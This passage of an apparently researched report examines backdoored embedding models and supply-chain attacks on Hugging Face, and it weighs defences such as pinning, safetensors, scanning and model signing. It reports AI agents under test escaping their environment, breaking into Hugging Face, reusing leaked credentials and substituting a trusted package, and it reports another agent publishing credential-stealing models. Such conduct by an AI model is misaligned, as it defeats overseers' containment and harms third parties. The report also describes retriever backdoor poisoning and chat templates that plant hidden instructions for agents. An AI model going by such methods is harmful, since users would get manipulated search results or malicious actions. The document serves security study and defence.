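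The team started from bge-large-en-v1.5, which ranked 57th of 208 models for retrieval in May 2025. They used a language model to write 750 poisoned examples for the brand and 2,000 for the web address, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The search collection combined 150,000 documents from the BEIR retrieval tests with documents that suited the attacker and similar ones that didn't. An attack counted as successful only if the top result was one the attacker wanted.

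| Goal | Success, original model | Success, poisoned model | Rank before | Implied rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative documents about Amazon | 18.2% | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| Documents with the chosen address | 18.5% | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |

The attacker's documents were relevant to the queries, so even a model without a backdoor would sometimes rank one first. The original model's 18% therefore isn't a sign of a backdoor.

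The brand attack could be practical even when the attacker can't add anything to a collection, because many collections already contain real complaints about large companies. The web address attack needs pages that contain the address, but a company promoting its own website would have plenty.

### What the experiment leaves open

Suri and colleagues calculated the ranks on their own computers and did not submit a poisoned model, because they wanted to avoid putting one on a real leaderboard. The experiment therefore shows that the model could earn the score, but not that it would pass MTEB's review. Their results section gives the ranks but not the underlying scores.

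The rise in rank is also a poor measure of how much the poisoning hurt the model's performance. The team trained on the public test data, which would raise almost any model's rank, and didn't report the rank of a model trained on the same data without the poison. If that model had reached 20th place, the brand backdoor would have lowered the rank by six places.

General usefulness is part of the training objective, but the results section doesn't report a separate measurement of it. A benchmark score can't serve as that measurement because the model was trained on the benchmark, so users might have found the model worse than its rank suggested. The section also doesn't report how often the model returned negative documents for eBay, so it is unclear how well the decoy examples worked.

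Other attacks suggest that a backdoored model may be able to rank highly without being trained on the tests. DisarmRAG, the small edit aimed at particular questions, lowered the GTE embedding model's scores on ordinary search by at most 3.5 points. In Octen's table, Octen-Embedding-8B averages 79.5 on RTEB's public tasks. A backdoored copy that lost 3.5 points would score 76.0 and come fourth, ahead of commercial models from Google and Voyage, though the loss might be larger for a different model and attack.

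Octen's rise shows that a newcomer can top an embedding leaderboard. The team fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on synthetic data for RTEB's subject areas, merged several specialist versions, and reached first place. An attacker with similar skills could start from the same public weights, though there is no sign that anything is wrong with Octen's models.

### Does a high rank bring downloads?

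Suri and colleagues argue that a high rank would lead to wide adoption, but they didn't test this. Their examples of fast adoption are s1, with over 10,000 downloads in May 2025, and Dolphin, with nearly 1.5 million. Both are text generators rather than embedding models, and they don't compare the models' downloads with their ranks. They describe Dolphin as lacking institutional backing, so its downloads do show that an unfamiliar publisher's model can be widely downloaded.

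There is some indirect evidence that rank matters to people who choose models. NVIDIA writes that many teams without labelled data rely on MTEB and BEIR, and it announced NV-Embed by reporting that the model had topped MTEB with a record score of 69.32. In a discussion of the zero-shot filter, an MTEB contributor said developers feel forced to top an "overfit" leaderboard because it is the page people see first. Publishers evidently think that rank brings attention, and they may have private sales or traffic figures to support this.

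Public download counts give a different picture. Three models have both a private RTEB score in Octen's table and a download count among those given earlier:

| Model | Private RTEB score | Monthly downloads, early May 2026 or before (millions) | July 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.2 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| bge-m3 | 67.3 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 67.0 | 2.5 | – |

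Bge-m3 had more than three times as many downloads as the better-scoring Qwen3 model. It also had about eight times as many as the GTE model, which scored almost the same. The Qwen3 model's downloads grew by 86% between the two counts, but this is weak evidence that good scores attract downloads, because bge-m3's grew by 68%. Rank clearly isn't the main driver of these counts, although automated traffic distorts all of them and three models can't establish a general pattern.

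Even MTEB's own instructions use a long-popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as the example for running a test. Baidya calls MTEB the de facto reference for embedding models, but in July 2026 still recommended an older E5 model as the open-source choice for people with no special requirements.

Rank may still affect new projects, whose downloads are hard to distinguish from those of older systems. A few thousand careful developers choosing a highly ranked model would barely change its download total, but an attacker might value them more than millions of automated test runs. A model in 26th place might also be easier to find than its rank suggests. Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard* notes that users can filter the leaderboard, so a small model could be well down the full table but near the top of a filtered one.

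MTEB's rule changes could help measure how leaderboard placement affects downloads. Publishers usually advertise a model when it enters the leaderboard, so a rise in downloads could come from either the listing or the advertising. But when MTEB dropped the private scores, some models moved up or down without being changed. The old zero-shot filter also hid strong models, which later reappeared. A researcher with daily download counts could compare the models that moved with those that didn't.

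### What the proposed remedies would stop

Suri and colleagues propose several changes to leaderboards, and MTEB's maintainers have already tried versions of some. The table lists the expected effect of each change, inferred from how it works. Nobody appears to have tested these changes against a poisoned embedding model.

| Remedy | Invented score | Score raised by training on the tests | Backdoored model with an honest score |
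|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns by maintainers | stops it | no effect | no effect |
| Declared training data | no effect | works only if the publisher is honest | no effect |
| Hidden tests that count towards rank | stops it | removes most of the benefit | no effect |
| Publisher verification | deters it | deters it | deters it |
| Searches for triggers | no effect | no effect | catches triggers that someone tries |

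Rerunning the public tests would have reproduced TrojanClimb's scores, because the poisoned models do perform that well on them. Reruns are still useful because they confirm that the file on the hub is the one that produced the score, but this only helps users who download that exact version.

Suri and colleagues suggest dividing the data into three parts to create hidden tests. Developers would get a small public part for tuning but would be banned from training on it. The maintainers would keep a second part to help them detect who had broken the ban, and would base the final ranking on the third and largest part, which only trusted auditors could inspect. This would have removed TrojanClimb's main advantage. It wouldn't affect an attacker who adds a backdoor to a model that is already good, because the hidden questions are unlikely to contain the trigger often enough to change the model's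 score much.

Publisher verification is the only remedy in the table that discourages all three kinds of abuse, but how well it works depends on what the leaderboard checks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models, required submitters to log in to Hugging Face, where anyone can quickly open an account. Checking a legal identity would deter more attackers, but it wouldn't help if someone took over a real publisher's account or if an honest team had trained on poisoned text pairs.

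Suri and colleagues also want users to be able to report suspicious models prominently. Hugging Face already lets people open a discussion on a model's page, but the model's owner can close it, and most visitors then won't see it. Reports work best for obvious faults, as when several users noticed that PromptGuard, a safety classifier, was marking most content as unsafe. But someone whose search for Amazon with a backdoored model returned mostly complaints might conclude that Amazon had unhappy customers.

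A leaderboard's maintainers could test for that kind of bias directly by taking a set of product questions, changing only the brand name, and comparing the tone of the documents that each version retrieves. Swapping Amazon for eBay should expose TrojanClimb's brand backdoor if its decoy examples worked, because only the Amazon questions would retrieve mostly negative documents. Testing a few hundred well-known brands would take little compute. The web address backdoor would be much harder to find this way, because the model is trained to ignore every address but one, and the maintainers would have to guess which.

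## Incident reports and scans of model hubs

Between March and November 2026, security researchers reported several attacks that used Hugging Face to spread harmful model files. In each attack described below, the harm came from a program or hidden instruction that the attacker packaged with a model or put in place of one. None of these attacks involved an embedding model with a backdoor in its weights.

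Researchers have uploaded two base encoders to the hub, POR and NeuBA, with backdoors in their weights. Their papers describe these models openly, so the uploads were demonstrations and not attacks.

### Fake models that carried malware

The attack with the highest download count was a fake OpenAI release. OpenAI had published a model called Privacy Filter, and in May 2026 someone copied its description almost word for word into a repository (a model's page and files) named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copied description, unlike the original, told users to run a script. The script first ran decoy code with fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the final stage was a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies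 and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that look machine-generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The same method would work for a backdoored embedding model, so an attacker could use the trending list, as well as a leaderboard, to get an unknown model noticed.

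HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded 13 days earlier. Both versions fetched their command from the same web address, which let the researchers link the two accounts.

A campaign in the autumn imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs before the model loads if the user allows it. In this campaign, the code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

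These repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. One of them, qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 downloads even though it contained no model. The hub's automatic scanners didn't flag it. Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, and 19 more repositories appeared within days.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that held only a 10.2-kilobyte file, which connected the victim's machine to the attacker's server. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it when the researchers found it.

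The other case dates from 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a report by the software company JFrog on an AI agent that published fake models to steal login details from servers. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the credential-stealing program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to a Hugging Face repository. The agent's second fake model had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

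At least three of these fakes contained no weights, so their makers didn't need to know how to train a model. Someone who wants to spread a backdoored embedding model, however, has to offer one that works well enough for people to keep it.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled the hub could alter a model that thousands of systems already load, without needing a fake one. In July 2026, intruders gained enough access to Hugging Face to make this a real concern.

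The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to the company's technical report, OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they broke out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems to find material that would help them solve the test. They got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose secrets and later run the agents' commands.

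In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that its published packages had been checked and were clean. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents obtained write access to source code, but the company's review found no unauthorized changes there, and the published packages matched their expected digital fingerprints. The timeline lists public models as unaffected.

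OpenAI differs on one point, reporting that agents modified a private source code repository on 13 July, proposing a change to it and setting off the automatic build system. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of no unauthorized changes at all. Dubach words the finding more carefully in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writing that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that shipped. This fits both accounts, since OpenAI says the proposed change never entered the product.

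The published evidence suggests that no one altered a public model during the breach. That evidence comes mainly from the company that was attacked, and noze points out that there was still no independent forensic analysis when the timeline appeared. The agents were looking for test answers and had no use for a tampered search model, so little can be inferred from their behavior about what another intruder with the same access would do.

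The exposed credentials described in OpenAI's report may matter more for embedding models than its more dramatic findings. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had found six others and used exposed tokens to create a repository. Anyone can look for credentials like these. If one belongs to the publisher of a popular model and allows changes to that model's files, whoever finds it can replace the weights without breaking into the hub.

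In another trick, an agent targeted the store inside OpenAI's network that kept local copies of outside software. The agent made the store save the agent's own software under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no sign that any system later ran it. A company that keeps local copies of hub models could face the same kind of substitution, and its records would still show the right model name.

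### Malspark's scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The researcher published the results under the project name Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes what the five models contained. All were in GGUF, a file format that people use to run language models on their own computers.

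Besides the weights, a GGUF file for a language model contains a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. A GGUF file can also have extra data after the weights. The programs usually used to load these files never read that data, so an attacker can store another program there without changing how the model behaves.

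An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" language models, each with a Windows program for spying and stealing hidden after the weights in the model file. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user copied that line into a Windows command prompt, it extracted the program from the model file and ran it.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models whose templates checked for the words "What is" in the user's message. If the words were present, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

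The timdedid models are the closest thing to a backdoor in these reports. They behave normally until a common phrase appears, much like the retriever backdoor triggered by "author". But the hidden behaviour is written as text in the template, and anyone who opens the template can read it.

The downloads divide as follows, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026):

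| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 |
| timdedid | three copies of one model | 482 |

The number of infected computers is unknown. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the article's title describes these downloads as victims. Loading the Mir2k files did no harm until someone ran the printed line, and most of the downloads may have come before the template contained it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported a later total of 2,807 downloads.

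By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, still found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The copy had 173 downloads, and its fingerprint matched the malicious file's.

Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and rewrote the templates only on the 26th, the day of the scan. A template check one day earlier would have passed both models, although their files already contained the hidden programs.

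### What the scan can't measure

The scan found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, or about 1.5 per million. Only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, according to Faisal, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. The scan didn't cover most kinds of tampering, so neither figure estimates the share of models on the hub that someone has tampered with.

It looked for suspicious chat templates and for data in places where a GGUF file shouldn't have any. ThreatRoundup gives the number of templates as 572,184, which is more than the number of GGUF repositories because other formats have templates too. Düzgün's software read them without running any model, which makes it possible to cover the whole hub but can't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

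Düzgün also released a tool that repairs infected files by removing the hidden data and leaving the weights unchanged. That approach is appropriate for this kind of attack, but any backdoor in the weights would remain in the repaired file.

If the NeuBA team's models were still online in November, they were among the 3.27 million repositories, but the scan could not have detected them. The scan also covers embedding models poorly, because they don't generate replies that a hidden instruction could change.

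The security company Protect AI reports far larger numbers. By May 2026 it had examined more than four million models and listed about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%), according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). The totals don't conflict, because Düzgün counted only confirmed attacks of two particular kinds, while Protect AI's issues can include files that are merely able to run code when opened. The cases The Next Web describes all involve code that runs on the user's machine, so Protect AI's total doesn't measure the rate of weight backdoors either.

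### Do attackers avoid weight backdoors, or does nobody look?

Attackers may leave weights alone because malware pays quickly. Nearly all the programs described above stole passwords, took over machines or mined cryptocurrency. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models earned about $5,000, or around 16 cents per download. The sum is small, but the money started to arrive within weeks and the attacker didn't have to train anything.

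An attacker who backdoors a retriever still has to find a way to profit from the changed search results. Promoting a website or hiding complaints about a product might be worth money to someone, but selling stolen passwords is a much more direct way to profit.

The timdedid models support this reading. Their maker wanted hidden behaviour with a trigger, and got it by editing a short text file instead of training a model. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned templates in July 2025, and the idea appeared in real attacks within 16 months. Weight backdoors for text encoders have been publicly known since January 2021, which seems like plenty of time for attackers to adopt them.

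This argument applies only to attackers who want money quickly. A government that wants certain documents to disappear from a rival's searches, or a company that wants its products to rank higher, would accept a long wait and would have good reason to avoid malware, because people notice it. Criminal campaigns provide almost no evidence about how such attackers behave.

The other possibility is that weight backdoors exist and go unseen because nobody looks for them. The attacks above were discovered through clues that a weight backdoor lacks. HiddenLayer could follow a web address in a script, and Düzgün could read an instruction in a template. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models left backup files behind, and JFrog's AI agent published its own keys. Victims are also much more likely to notice malware than a wrong search result. Pluto Security watched nine machines, probably from one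 cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had intervened.

Malware written in plain Python got past the hub's scanners several times, so there is little reason to expect them to notice a slight change among a model's hundreds of millions of weights.

How much the lack of cases counts depends on how likely each one would have been to come to light. Suppose the hub holds $n$ backdoored embedding models, and each has a probability $r$ of being discovered and reported, independently of the others. Then

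$$P(\text{no reports})=(1-r)^n$$

With ten such models and a 30% chance of discovery for each, the probability of no reports is about 3%, so finding none would be good evidence that there aren't ten. With a 1% chance for each, that probability is about 90%, so finding none would be only very weak evidence. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery, $r$, for weight backdoors. For the reasons above, it is probably much closer to 1%, which makes the absence of such cases from these reports weak evidence that they don't exist.

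Both readings could also be partly true. Attackers may gain so much more from malware that very few of them backdoor model weights, and those few may go unnoticed.

### An observation that would tell them apart

Searching the weights themselves would help show whether attackers leave them alone or backdoors go unreported because nobody looks. A good search should find backdoors only in the second case. The 132 popular embedding models in the May 2026 download lists are few enough for researchers to test every one. They could add a random sample of, say, 1,000 less popular models, including fine-tuned and converted copies, where an unknown publisher attracts less attention.

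Finding nothing would be convincing only if the method could have found something. The researchers should therefore mix in embedding models that a separate team has secretly backdoored, using the attacks from the laboratory experiments, and count how many the search catches. If it catches a share $d$ of these and finds no real case in a random sample of $n$ models, the true share of backdoored models is, with 95% confidence, below about

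$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

For 1,000 models and a search that catches 80% of the planted backdoors, this upper limit is 0.375%, or fewer than 4 in 1,000. Dozens of the 10,000 or more models on the hub could still be backdoored, but the practice would hardly be common. If the search missed most of the planted backdoors, the question would remain as open as it is now.

The researchers would spend much of their time on false alarms. At the 92.8% accuracy that Wei and colleagues reported for their detector, a search would misjudge 72 out of 1,000 models, and if real backdoors are rare, nearly all 72 would be clean. Wei and colleagues also designed the detector for base encoders with fixed target vectors, so it might do worse on a retriever like the one triggered by "author". The researchers would have to check by hand whether each suspicious model's supposed trigger changes search results in a way that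 could benefit somebody, because a word could have an odd vector by accident of training.

Such a search would still miss a backdoored model that an attacker made for a single company and that only a few people downloaded. People are more likely to discover these models through a mistake like the forgotten backup files, or by investigating why a particular search system keeps returning the wrong document.

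## Checks on files and publishers

Testing a model's weights for a backdoor is still a research problem, but an organization can check in minutes whether a model file has changed, whether opening it could run code, and which account published it. Most of these checks come from software security, where the danger is malicious code. They help against a backdoored embedding model only in some circumstances.

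### File hashes and pinned revisions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as a given one. If an organization records a model's hash and checks the file against it before each use, a match shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded.

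*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a stored hash can't show whether the bytes were right in the first place, so a file that matches its hash may never have been safe. The source of the hash also matters, because an attacker who can replace a file on the hub can often change the hash displayed next to it.

Developers can also pin a download to a specific revision. Hugging Face keeps each model in Git, a version control system that gives every saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents. A developer who passes that identifier to the loading function gets the same files every time, even if the publisher later uploads new ones. Without it, the function fetches the current version. Pinning to a branch or tag name is less reliable because the publisher can move the name to a different commit.

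Pinning a system to one version of an established model is probably the easiest defence against someone hijacking that model, since a system pinned before the hijacking keeps loading the old weights. But somebody has to decide when to change the pinned version, and might choose one that an attacker uploaded.

Few projects pin their models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications with at least 100 GitHub stars as of February 2024, and 47 of them (12%) specified a model version. That count includes versions given as tags as well as commits. In 59% of the projects, model names appeared only in the source code, so a company using one of those applications would have to read the code to learn which models it loads.

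The files behind an unpinned model name sometimes change. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that model files changed within the same repository for about a third of the models studied. Most of these changes were presumably harmless, so a malicious one wouldn't stand out.

### The safetensors format

Many older checkpoints use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs while loading it, so it can carry malware. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file holds only the values of the weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

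The format therefore protects a user from code in the weights file, but it can store a backdoored copy of E5 just as well as the original.

Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. The danger is smaller than that share suggests, because many of these repositories also offer a safetensors version. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month, compared with over 400 million for those with only pickle files. Still, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models had only pickle files.

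Since November 2024, the default loader in PyTorch, the library that reads most of these files, has rejected any pickle file that calls functions outside a short approved list. But in a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a file that this loader would reject, and some libraries turn the protection off so that their models load.

Users can also convert pickle files to safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises checking a model's performance after conversion. A stricter security check is to load both files on an isolated machine and compare the weights, which should be identical if the conversion kept the same precision. This is worth doing when a stranger made the conversion, because an edit as small as DisarmRAG's might not show up in a performance test.

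### Malware scans

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit and shows the result as a badge, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools: ClamAV for known malware, PickleScan for dangerous commands in pickle files, TruffleHog for passwords and other secrets, and further scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025) added its own results to the hub's file pages in October 2025.

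Pickle scanners mostly check the functions that a file calls against a list of forbidden ones. Kellas and colleagues got two malicious test models past two leading scanners. One model called dangerous functions that were missing from the lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly. JFrog's scanner also parses the code it finds, which is meant to reduce false alarms about harmless code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

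A clean badge means only that the scanners detected nothing dangerous in the file, and a backdoored retriever in safetensors format should get one too. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel also consider backdoors in weights nearly impossible to find with conventional scanning.

### Limits on custom code

Some embedding models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so they need Python code bundled with the model. The fake Qwen2 models used this kind of code to install malware. Bundled code is supposed to run only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. It then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

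Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). About 13% of the repositories with custom code, or roughly 4,800, had the feature-extraction tag that many embedding models have.

If the option is off and the library works as intended, none of the repository's Python files run, but the weights still load, with any backdoor they contain.

Turning the option on gives an attacker a much easier way to build a retriever backdoor. Without any training, a few lines of Python could check a query for the word "author" and return a different vector. Anyone who read the file could find such a backdoor, but the hub's scanners are little help. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the repositories they had collected and found nothing in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly inspect model files, so a clean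 result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

An organization that needs such a model can review its code once and then pin that revision. Some developers mistakenly believe that pinning a revision also grants permission to run code, or that granting permission also pins the revision. Pinning the model may not be enough, because its custom code can download more files, and those files can change if the download has no pinned revision of its own. A code checker flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub in the code that Siddiq and colleagues collected.

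The option has also failed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library. The library checked for custom code in one request and loaded the model in another, so an attacker who changed the files in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could run code without permission. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the library Sentence Transformers is built on, and Hugging Face acknowledged it.

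### Verified organizations and signed commits

Hugging Face gives some organizations a verified badge. As Siddiq and colleagues explain, the badge confirms the organization's identity but doesn't mean anyone has audited its models. It can help users tell a real company's account from an imitation, such as the one behind the fake OpenAI release.

If an attacker takes over a verified account, the badge makes the attacker's uploads look trustworthy. The risk of a takeover grows with the number of people who have access. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) notes that any member of an organization with write permission could change every model the organization owned. If the Sentence Transformers account still works that way, one such member's stolen password could let an attacker tamper with all its models.

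Signed commits are meant to show who made a change. Git lets people enter any name and email address as the author, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of committing as Elon Musk. To prove authorship, a developer signs the commit with a private key and adds the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. The hub then marks the commit as "Verified".

A thief who has only a publisher's access token can upload new weights but can't sign the commit with the publisher's private key. Signing helps less if the thief can log in to the account, because they can add a new key in its settings and sign with that.

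A downloader could notice the switch by comparing the new key with the old one, but Hugging Face didn't publish users' keys when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined the hub. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the company replied that it had discussed the feature but had no date for it. Without the keys, a user has to trust the hub's own display, which doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the hub.

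The 2023 study, the most recent count, found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organizations had a repository with signed commits. The share of repositories with signed commits may be quite different now.

Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload models from automated build systems without storing a Hugging Face token there, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Instead, the build system proves its identity for each upload. This would prevent some token leaks like those that OpenAI's agents found, but an attacker who takes over the build system can still publish models.

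In December 2024, an attacker released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious versions came from the project's own release process and had valid signed records of their origin. The attacker uploaded later ones with a leaked token, and their lack of signed records helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

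### Signing a model, step by step

A signed commit is tied to one hub. A model signature is a separate file that can travel with the model to any server. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. Publishers can use a long-lived key of their own or Sigstore, a free signing service that does away with long-lived keys. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the tool, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains the certificates behind it. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

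1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the configuration, and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly made public key. It expires after about ten minutes.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key, which nobody needs to keep afterwards.
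4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.
5. The publisher distributes the signature file, which contains the manifest, along with the model.
6. The downloader enters the identity that should have signed the model. The tool checks the signature, certificate and log entry, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

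Apart from the log entry and the certificate's own validity, the tool accepts the model if

$$\text{Verify}(k,M,\sigma)=1,\qquad I=I^*,\qquad H(f_i)=h_i\ \text{ for every file } i$$

Here $M$ is the manifest, $\sigma$ the signature and $k$ the public key in the certificate. $I$ is the identity in the certificate, and $I^*$ is the one the downloader expects. $H(f_i)$ is the hash of a downloaded file, and $h_i$ is the hash listed for it in the manifest. None of these conditions depends on what the model does with a query.

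### A backdoored model that passes

Suppose a company called Lumen is the attacker. It trains a retriever that returns one chosen article whenever a query contains "author", signs the model under its own name and publishes it. The table shows what happens when a downloader checks the model and three altered copies for Lumen's signature. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Model | Hash of the weights file | Hash in the manifest | Signer | Result |
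|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen's backdoored model | 7c1e | 7c1e | Lumen | passes |
| Copy with one weight changed | b940 | 7c1e | Lumen | fails |
| Copy with the backdoor removed | 25fa | 7c1e | Lumen | fails |
| Copy with one weight changed, signed again | b940 | b940 | somebody else | fails |

The repaired copy and the tampered one both fail the signature check because neither is the file that Lumen signed. A file that passes gives investigators a name to start from, which might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but an attacker with no reputation to protect can sign with a new Google account.

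The last copy would pass if the downloader entered the second signer's identity, so the check works only if the downloader knows who should have signed. A valid signature alone doesn't show that the signer trained the model, because anyone can download any model and sign it. Sigstore's own instructions do this with BERT from Hugging Face as an example.

### Where signing helps, and where it starts too late

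Signing can protect users from a hijacked hub account if the publisher's signing identity is separate from that account. The attacker can then replace the weights but can't sign them as the publisher. This protection disappears if the hub signs for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, in which the hub automatically signs each model with the uploader's hub identity. This would be much easier for publishers, but an attacker logged in as the publisher would also get a valid signature. Nesbitt describes the same weakness in software registries, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

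The public log may help after a theft, because publishers can search it for signatures they didn't make. That works only if they look.

On 22 November 2026, Chainguard reported a serious flaw in Sigstore, and its maintainers released fixes the same day. The software accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. Combined with a weakness in how the software handled timestamps, this let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely, even after the ten-minute certificate had expired.

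A signature also doesn't detect tampering that happened before signing. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, on the stated assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so a model altered between training and signing would still get a valid signature. Poisoned text pairs enter even earlier, through the training data, so an honest team would sign the resulting model without knowing it was backdoored.

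Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard, that Sigstore's model signatures don't cover the origin of training data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add this information to the signed file with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A signature would stop others from altering the publisher's list of data sources undetected, but it wouldn't show that the list was complete or the data clean.

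### How many models carry signatures?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers have to verify the signatures themselves. NVIDIA's NIM software, which runs such models, automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, but checking a signature is a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The number of signed models therefore doesn't show how many users are protected.

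Nobody appears to have published a count of model signatures on Hugging Face. Verma and Patel write that open models are rarely signed, but give no figures. The 2023 audit covered signed commits rather than model signatures.

No published audit seems to cover the most downloaded embedding models either, so there is no reliable figure for how many of them are signed today. A researcher could count them in a day or two by looking for a signature file next to the weights of each of the 132 models in the download lists and trying to verify any that exist. The researcher should also record whether each publisher has announced which identity it signs with. Without that announcement, someone who downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would have nothing to compare the signer's name with.

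### The checks against four threats

The table shows whether each check would stop a backdoor in the weights. An "altered download" is a file someone changed after the publisher released it, for instance on a company's local copy of the hub. The entries follow from how the checks work and assume the user carries them out.

| Check | Altered download | Hijacked account | Malicious publisher | Poisoned training data |
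|---|---|---|---|---|
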